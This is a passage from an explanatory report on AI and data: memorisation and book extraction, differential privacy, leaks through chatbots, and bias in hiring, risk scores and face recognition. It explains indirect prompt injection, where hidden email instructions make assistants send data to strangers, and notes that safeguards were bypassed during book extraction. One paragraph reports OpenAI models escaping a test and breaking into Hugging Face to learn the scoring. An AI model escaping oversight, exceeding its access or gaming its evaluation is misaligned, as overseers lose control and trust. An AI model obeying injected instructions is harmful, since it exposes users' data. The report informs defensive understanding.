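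Research on what models memorise is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including a real person's contact details. Later work found that larger models memorise more.

To measure memorisation, researchers typically take a passage from the training data, give the model the first part and calculate the chance that it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 37 words of English. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the chance of the whole continuation is the product of the 50 probabilities:

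p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 per cent chance, its chance of producing the whole passage is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model's chance of producing it in full was at least 0.1 per cent, a demanding standard that requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. In a novel published after the models were trained, no passage had even one chance in a thousand trillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

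A 0.1 per cent chance of reproduction per attempt is small for one user but adds up over many users' attempts. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one reproduction. That chance is about 10 per cent with 100 attempts and about 95 per cent with 3,000. These figures assume that every attempt starts from the right opening, which few ordinary users would supply.

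The length of the match matters because a good model can guess a short phrase it never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on continuations of only ten tokens from Wikipedia. The model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as passages from inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was false. Counting only exact matches, however, misses some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example with no measured chance of exact reproduction but an 86 per cent chance of reproduction with at most five small changes.

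### Books recovered from models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. Most models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. The team extracted a near-perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book from it.

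Averages conceal such cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from across Books3. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the share was under 0.4 per cent in every model tested. J. K. Rowling would therefore have had much better evidence against Meta than Kadrey did. Cooper and colleagues think this variation makes it harder for authors to sue as a class, because a court would have to look at each book, but it also undermines the developers' claim that models hold only statistical patterns.

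Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but they do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? | Cost of the main run |
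|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. The team also extracted at least 94 per cent of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, from Claude. Most other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, even though the team mainly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised. The experiments came after the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings, so neither judge had seen them. All four models are now out of date.

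Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had recovered up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after giving the models some further training. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books, and the longest unbroken passage they recovered was more than 460 words.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the studies of open and commercial models above, disputes the headline figure because it counts any match of five words or more and pools the matches from a hundred attempts at each excerpt. Cooper argues that this produces fragments nobody could put in order without owning the book. Liu and colleagues did compare their results with unrelated books, but Cooper wanted them to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, to see how much of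 the figure was due to chance.

Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of the objection. When they tested books by authors whose work was not used in the further training, 77 per cent of the matched text lay in runs of five to nine words and under 6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. The evidence is much stronger for a few books. Runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, far more than guesswork could explain. The study therefore shows extensive memorisation of some books, but does not support 85 to 90 per cent as a measure of it.

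The models probably learned from complete copies of the books, not from quotations on websites. About 90 per cent of the passages over 150 words did not appear in two very large collections of web pages, while 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate libraries.

### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so developers can remove duplicates before training. A program searches for long runs of identical text and for nearly identical documents, and keeps one copy of each. In a 2022 paper, Katherine Lee and colleagues reported that one widely used collection of web text contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained after duplicates were removed produced memorised text about a tenth as often, and needed less training to reach the same accuracy.

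Removing duplicates from training data has drawbacks, though a company that can train a large model can afford the search. The developer must decide how similar two passages have to be to count as duplicates. A strict rule leaves in slightly different editions of the same novel, while a loose one removes useful text, such as different versions of a law. Developers also deliberately repeat their best sources during training because this improves the model, which brings back some of the duplication. A model can also memorise a passage that appeared only once in its training data, so removing duplicates reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that the model won't retain a particular person's data.

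### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the result. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two sets of data that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

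Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including your record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. Suppose a model trained without your record would have a one in a million chance of producing your telephone number. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including the record can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. If ε is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the guarantee is very weak.

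To train a model with differential privacy, the developer caps how much any one record can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. The model can still learn patterns that run through millions of records, but not a detail found in only one. It also loses useful rare facts and needs more computing power to reach a given standard. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, with ε, the limit on privacy loss, at 2 or less. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

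The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is 1,024 tokens, far shorter than a novel. If the same passage appears in five records, the multiplier for that passage can reach e^(5ε), which at an ε of 2 is again about 22,000. A developer therefore needs to remove duplicates before differential privacy can give much protection.

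## Data stolen or leaked through AI systems in use

Private data also reaches AI systems after training. People type it into chatbots, and companies connect AI assistants to their email, files and customer records. This data can leak or be stolen in four main ways: someone gives a chatbot material that was not theirs to share, hidden instructions make an assistant send data to a stranger, attackers break into an AI company or a product connected to it, or a company exposes its users' chats by mistake.

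Two large annual studies give some idea of how often this happens. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if data definitely reached someone with no right to it, so a file that was merely left exposed does not count. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, so its percentages do not measure the risk to an ordinary company.

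Both publishers sell security services. IBM presents its findings next to advice on securing AI agents and replacing old encryption. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article about IBM's study, security teams quietly use the study to justify next year's budget.

### Confidential material typed into chatbots

In spring 2023, soon after Samsung's chip division let its engineers use ChatGPT, Korean media reported that employees had pasted in confidential source code to check for errors and a record of an internal meeting to turn into minutes. Samsung banned such tools on company devices in May because it worried that it could not retrieve or delete data on another company's servers. Nobody has shown that a competitor saw the code.

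Leaks of this kind can affect people who have never used a chatbot. In March 2025, a contractor for the reconstruction authority of New South Wales, Australia, uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet about applicants to a housing programme for flood victims. It contained names, addresses and some health information, and the authority initially thought that up to 3,000 people might be affected. When it told the public in October, it had found no sign that anyone had published the data. The upload was a breach by Verizon's definition only if OpenAI itself counts as someone with no right to the data.

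Members of the public also enter their own secrets, such as symptoms, debts and legal troubles. The operator keeps the conversations for some time, and a court can demand them. In the *New York Times* case, the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not involved in the lawsuit. This was a lawful disclosure rather than a leak, but many users had probably assumed nobody else would ever read what they wrote.

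Many employees now use AI at work, often without their employer's knowledge. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Of those using AI services on these devices, 67 per cent used accounts that did not belong to the company. An employer cannot see what goes into such an account, or close it when the employee leaves. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), overstates the finding by giving the 45 per cent as the share using unapproved tools. The study counted all regular use, "authorized or not".

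Verizon also analysed what employees sent to AI tools, using 858,440 events logged by software that companies install to detect confidential files being sent outside the company. Employees most often sent source code, followed by images and structured data such as tables, and 3.2 per cent of policy violations involved research or technical documents. Use of unapproved AI was the third most common kind of non-malicious insider action in these records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. However, these are breaches of company rules, and some may have involved nothing more sensitive than a few lines of routine code. The data indicate that opportunities for a damaging leak are common, but do not measure how often such leaks occur.

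IBM found that the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI more than doubled to 43 per cent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* gives the previous year's figure as 20 per cent of 600 organisations. An incident can involve unapproved AI even if the data did not leak through a chatbot. Some of the increase may also have come from companies starting to look for such tools, since more than two thirds still had no process for limiting them.

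### Hidden instructions

An AI assistant that reads a user's email also reads messages from strangers. One of those messages might tell the assistant to find the user's passwords and send them to the author, perhaps in white text on a white background so that the user doesn't see it. When the user asks for a summary of new messages, the assistant may follow the stranger's instruction as well as writing the summary. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

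The problem is hard to fix because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. An ordinary program looking up a customer in a database can pass the name separately from the command, so a name that looks like a command has no effect. Developers can mark where the email begins and train the model to ignore orders inside it. This makes the attack less likely to work, but the model has only learned a tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording the message. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the flaw may never be fully fixed.

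Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has said that it becomes dangerous when a system can read private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and has some way of sending information out. If any of the three is missing, a hidden instruction cannot steal data in this way. An assistant that summarises only public web pages has no private data to leak, and one that works only on a company's own documents does not read text from outsiders, provided that they cannot add to those documents. The most useful assistants meet all three conditions, because people want an assistant that can read an invitation, check their calendar and reply.

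In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email, and if Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could pass internal information to the sender. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure. It knew of no case in which an attacker had used the flaw to steal customer data.

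Most published examples are also demonstrations, but criminals have begun to take an interest. In February 2026, a researcher disclosed that hidden instructions could expose the credentials used to publish Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. About a week later, someone with stolen credentials released an unauthorised version, which users downloaded roughly 4,000 times before Cline's makers withdrew it. It included an unwanted but otherwise legitimate program, though whoever released it could as easily have included one that copied users' files.

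No one knows how often attacks succeed. In July, IBM (2026) announced that more than 20 per cent of the organisations in its study had reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. That category could include both hidden-instruction attacks and ordinary break-ins at companies that supply chatbots.

### Breaches of AI companies and connected products

An AI assistant's supplier often holds digital keys to its customers' data, and thieves can steal these without tricking a model. Drift, a sales chatbot from the American company Salesloft, talked to visitors on its customers' websites and could exchange information with Salesforce, a service where businesses keep client records. It connected to Salesforce using tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy records from the Salesforce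 accounts of Drift's customers. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

Security Point Break (2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, suffered a breach although nobody had directly compromised its own infrastructure. The stolen records were mainly business contact details and some messages to customer support. The messages can be valuable to attackers because people sometimes include passwords when they ask for help. Google found that the attackers had searched the copied data for passwords, so one breach could lead to others.

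This was an observed breach with many victims, but AI had little to do with how it worked. Thieves could have done the same with a calendar app that held similar tokens. Chatbots and agents add to the danger mainly because they are more useful when they have access to more systems, so customers connect them to many. Verizon found that outside suppliers played some part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from about 30 per cent a year earlier. That figure covers suppliers of every kind, so AI suppliers did not necessarily cause the increase.

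AI companies are also targets. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, information that a criminal could not easily sell. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

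### Chats exposed by mistake

A ChatGPT bug in March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of about 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Larger exposures have come from "share" buttons, which create a web page so that the user can send a conversation to a friend. In summer 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results, some about mental health or trouble at work. Users had ticked a box allowing this, but many evidently had not understood it, and OpenAI removed the option. Weeks later, *Forbes* reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button gave users no warning that the page would be searchable.

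Operators also leave whole databases open. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz could show that the chats were exposed, but not whether anyone malicious had found them first. According to Verizon, security researchers usually report misconfigured databases, but nobody knows how many other people copied the data without reporting it.

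Employees' errors, such as sending data to the wrong person or leaving it unprotected, caused nearly 9 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's study, and 98 per cent of the breaches they caused exposed personal data. There is no separate figure for chat records, but a leaked chat may do more harm than a leaked customer list because people tell chatbots things they would never enter in a form.

### Copying a model through its answers

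AI companies also complain that competitors steal their models' abilities through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The original model's weights never leave its owner's computers, and the process need not involve users' records. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

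In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round restrictions on customers in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the targeting of abilities that American companies try to protect.

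Some dates in the accusation conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before several other models on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, and a wrong date does not make the whole charge false, but outsiders cannot check the underlying evidence.

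In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. The agencies themselves accuse the Chinese companies of violating terms of use. Copyright offers the American companies little protection, because the US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without enough human authorship. Opening accounts under false identities could break other laws, such as those against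 fraud, regardless of what the customer did with the answers.

OpenAI argues that it may train its models on newspaper articles without the publishers' permission, but it forbids competitors to train theirs on ChatGPT's output, a practice called distillation. It can reply that its customers agree to its terms when they open an account, whereas a reader of a public web page may have agreed to nothing. That distinction is reasonable in contract law, but it does not make distillation any more like theft than copying the articles is.

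### Encrypted data

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have named the affected standards or disclosed whether the weaknesses break them completely. Stored data is at risk because, as NSA (2026) warns, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Moving to newer encryption cannot protect the copies they have already taken.

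## Algorithmic bias: what it means, how it is measured and where it is found

Unlike fraud and data theft, bias in automated decisions is usually unintentional. A system can treat one group of people worse than others even though its developer wanted an accurate score and its deployer wanted to save time. The people affected may never notice, because rejected applicants do not find out how the system treated everyone else.

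### Four meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is a consistent error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and so is a fraud score that overstates everybody's risk by five points, though neither is unfair to any particular group.

Unequal treatment means that a system gives someone a different result because of the group they belong to. A researcher can test for it by changing only the name on a CV and seeing whether the result changes. Unequal outcomes mean that groups get different results, even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. For example, software that rejects anyone with a two-year career gap will reject more mothers than fathers.

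An AI system can harm people by portraying them in a demeaning way, even when it makes no decision about them. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. The insult was a harm in itself, although nobody lost a job or a loan as a result.

Algorithmic bias here means systematic differences between groups in a system's errors or outcomes that people judge unfair. Some differences are not considered unfair. For example, a breast-screening programme invites far more women than men, and few people would object. Measurement alone therefore cannot establish whether a system is biased. Chouldechova (2016) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

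### Where bias comes from

One source of bias is unrepresentative data. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an extreme example. Face recognition software whose training pictures included only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and would be poor at telling other Black people apart. Real collections are less lopsided, but an influential early one, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was 77.5 per cent men because its makers took the pictures from news stories. Software from Western developers has tended to do better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while software from East Asia has tended to do the reverse.

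A dataset can contain the same number of faces from each racial group and still present the groups differently. BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of face images, includes the same number of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame, which could affect what a system learned from them.

Past discrimination can also get into the labels, the recorded outcomes a system learns to predict. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the tool was learning the company's past preferences correctly.

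A subtler problem arises when developers cannot measure what they want and use a convenient stand-in. The best-known case is an American health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. Hospitals used it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as more nursing time. No database records "need", so the developer had the algorithm predict each patient's future medical costs instead. Sicker people generally cost more, but the American health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

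The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as ill. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of referred patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

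The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would have changed nothing. It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only its cost predictions would have found no bias. The researchers discovered the problem because they had separate records of the patients' health. A version they developed with the algorithm's developer, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

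### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a court uses a score to label defendants as high or low risk, and later finds out who committed another offence. There are at least three ways to check whether the label is fair to two groups of defendants.

Equal selection rates mean that the court labels the same share of each group high risk. This is easy to check without knowing what happened later, and New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools relies on a similar comparison. However, the measure does not account for any real difference between the groups.

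The equal error rates standard requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the court labelled high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labelled low risk.

Equal predictive value requires a label to be equally accurate for each group. If 70 per cent of the defendants labelled high-risk in one group reoffend, the rate should also be 70 per cent among those labelled high-risk in the other.

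All three sound like things a fair system ought to have. But if the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic score can satisfy both of the last two. Chouldechova showed this with a short equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, PPV the predictive value and p the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The equation follows from the definitions of these rates, as an example with 1,000 people shows. Suppose that half of them reoffend, that the score misses 30 per cent of those (FNR = 0.3), and that 70 per cent of high-risk labels are correct (PPV = 0.7). The score correctly labels 350 of the 500 reoffenders high-risk. Those 350 make up 70 per cent of the high-risk labels, so there are 500 labels in total and 150 are wrong. The 150 people wrongly labelled are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the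 false positive rate is 30 per cent.

In a second group of 1,000 people, only 30 per cent reoffend, and the other two numbers stay the same. The score correctly labels 210 of the 300 reoffenders as high-risk and gives 300 high-risk labels in total, 90 of them wrong. Because 700 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is only about 13 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though a high-risk label is equally reliable in both.

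Better prediction would mean far fewer people were wrongly labelled high risk. If 90 per cent of the labels were correct instead of 70, the false positive rates would be about 8 and 3 per cent. The ratio between the two rates would remain the same, because it depends only on the groups' base rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently reached a similar result in 2016.

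### The dispute over COMPAS

This result explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the score was biased against Black people. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The figures below come from Chouldechova's reanalysis of ProPublica's data. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

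| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those with a high-risk label | about 62% | about 59% |
| High-risk label among all defendants | about 59% | about 34% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows and Northpointe the fourth, and both cited true figures. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value for both groups (61 per cent) and missed the same share of reoffenders in each (38 per cent), the equation would still give false positive rates of about 41 per cent for Black defendants and 25 per cent for white ones. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found.

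The gap can still do harm. If a high-risk label leads to jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend are about twice as likely to be jailed as white defendants who would not reoffend. Chouldechova also found that the gap remained among defendants who faced only minor charges and had few earlier offences.

A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. A Black and a white defendant with the same score could then get different labels, which is unequal treatment and in many settings illegal. The choice also depends on what the label is for. An unfair high-risk label matters most if it leads to detention. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment or help with housing, the people with reason to complain are those wrongly labelled low-risk.

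The base rates can be disputed because, as with benefit fraud, the records show only who was caught. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, that explains some of the 12-point difference in the first row. The equation does not account for this, because it takes the recorded outcomes as given.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can test for bias more directly in hiring, by sending employers matched applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's identity. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 50 per cent more often than those with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance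 of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers have since used the same method to test language models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. For each advertisement they made four pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. They told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a telephone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the other 13, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear difference.

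The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference on race or sex.

These gaps come from a minority of cases. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first pushed models past equality and then back towards it. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from before 2024 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

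A study of pay, by contrast, found a bias against women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, varying sex (two) and racial or ethnic group (six) but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, mostly older ones, estimated a suitable salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male version. Racial differences were less consistent.

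Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers added stereotyped descriptions to the male and female versions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women, because real references often differ in this way. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The models also described the women as warmer and less assertive, though they were largely repeating the words they had been given.

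Context can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a simple instruction not to discriminate worked in a bare test but failed once they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. Keita and colleagues report that these gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

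The three studies measured different decisions by different models, so their results do not contradict each other. But they make it hard to defend any general claim that AI recruiters are biased against women or against Black people. In another experiment, reviewed by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Reporting results only for women and for Black applicants would have hidden the fact that Black men did worst.

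An employer therefore learns little from somebody else's audit and needs to test the model it uses, with its own instructions, on the decision it makes. How much a gap matters depends on the share of applicants interviewed. Two percentage points is a serious disadvantage if an employer interviews 6 per cent of applicants, but a slight one if it interviews 80 per cent. A preference for Black or female candidates is still unequal treatment, as Gao and colleagues say of the reversal they found.

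### Dialect, and the limits of direct questions

Nobody in these experiments asked the models what they thought of Black people or women. Nearly all current models would give an unobjectionable answer to that question, but it would reveal surprisingly little about how they make decisions.

The clearest demonstration concerns African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. For example, "she be working late" means she usually works late. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models short texts in this dialect and in standard American English, often with the same meaning. They never mentioned race. They asked each model what the writer was probably like, what job they might have, and how a court should treat them.

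The models assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted speakers of the dialect in 69 per cent of cases and speakers of standard English in 62 per cent. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

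One reason is how developers train models. A model learns from text to associate ways of speaking with kinds of people. Many of the training examples in post-training involve openly sensitive questions, so the model also learns to respond carefully when a request mentions race. That caution may not carry over to a request to choose between two job applicants, because it looks quite different. The model produces each answer from the patterns that the particular request activates, not from a settled opinion that it applies in both cases.

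Training can also worsen bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections, partly because developers' filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English.

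In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found the same gap between words and choices in eight models. They adapted methods that psychologists use to measure associations people may not admit to or be aware of. The models did well on direct questions about prejudice but showed stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health when they had to match names with words or choose between two people. GPT-4, for instance, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white names for supervisory jobs.

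A model's bias can be easier to see when it has to choose between people than when it judges each one separately. If it considers two good candidates one at a time, it may approve both, but if only one can have the job, even a slight preference decides who gets it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports this effect for dialect, although it measured stereotypes, not actual decisions. Recruiters usually have more good candidates than vacancies, so an audit that has the model judge each CV separately may miss some of the bias.

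Karvonen and Marks also examined the internal workings of the models that were open to inspection. A model processing a CV represents the information as long lists of numbers. They found directions in these numbers that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the model was running. The gap in interview rates typically fell below 1 per cent and never exceeded 2.5 per cent. So the models had been inferring race and sex from the CV and using them in their decisions, regardless of how they would have answered if asked directly.

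### Face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a cut-off. It can fail to match two pictures of the same person or match pictures of two different people. Missed matches depend mainly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting, for example, can underexpose dark skin. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from NIST, the American standards agency that tests this software, explains that the rate of false matches differs between groups even when the pictures are excellent.

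NIST last updated its summary table in March 2025. For the table, NIST sets each program's cut-off so that about three comparisons in 100,000 produce a false match overall, then counts false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to FAS, the best-performing program had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold difference.

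That comparison sets the best result against the worst, and the rates for such narrow groups are uncertain. Averages across the top ten programs are more informative. False matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. FAS warns that cameras and labelling errors may differ between countries and explain part of this. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the racial difference it finds in practice is only a factor of about 1.5, but the company sells the software.

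In NIST's tests of facial recognition programs on good photographs, error rates fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. If a phone wrongly unlocks once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, the difference hardly matters. Differences between groups matter more in police searches, where errors are more likely because the pictures are often poor and the software compares each one with millions of others.

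*Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), shows how such searches magnify the difference. Imagine a police database with 100,000 faces, 20,000 from group A and 80,000 from group B. The software wrongly matches two members of group A once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of group B once in 10 million, and never confuses the groups. If the police search for 1,000 innocent people from each group who are not in the database, they can expect about 200 false matches for group A and eight for group B. Group A makes up a fifth of the database but accounts for 96 per cent of the false matches. The imbalance grows if the police also search for members of group A more often or add more of them to the database.

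Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). When the right person was in the database, the software found them more than 99 per cent of the time at the setting police use.

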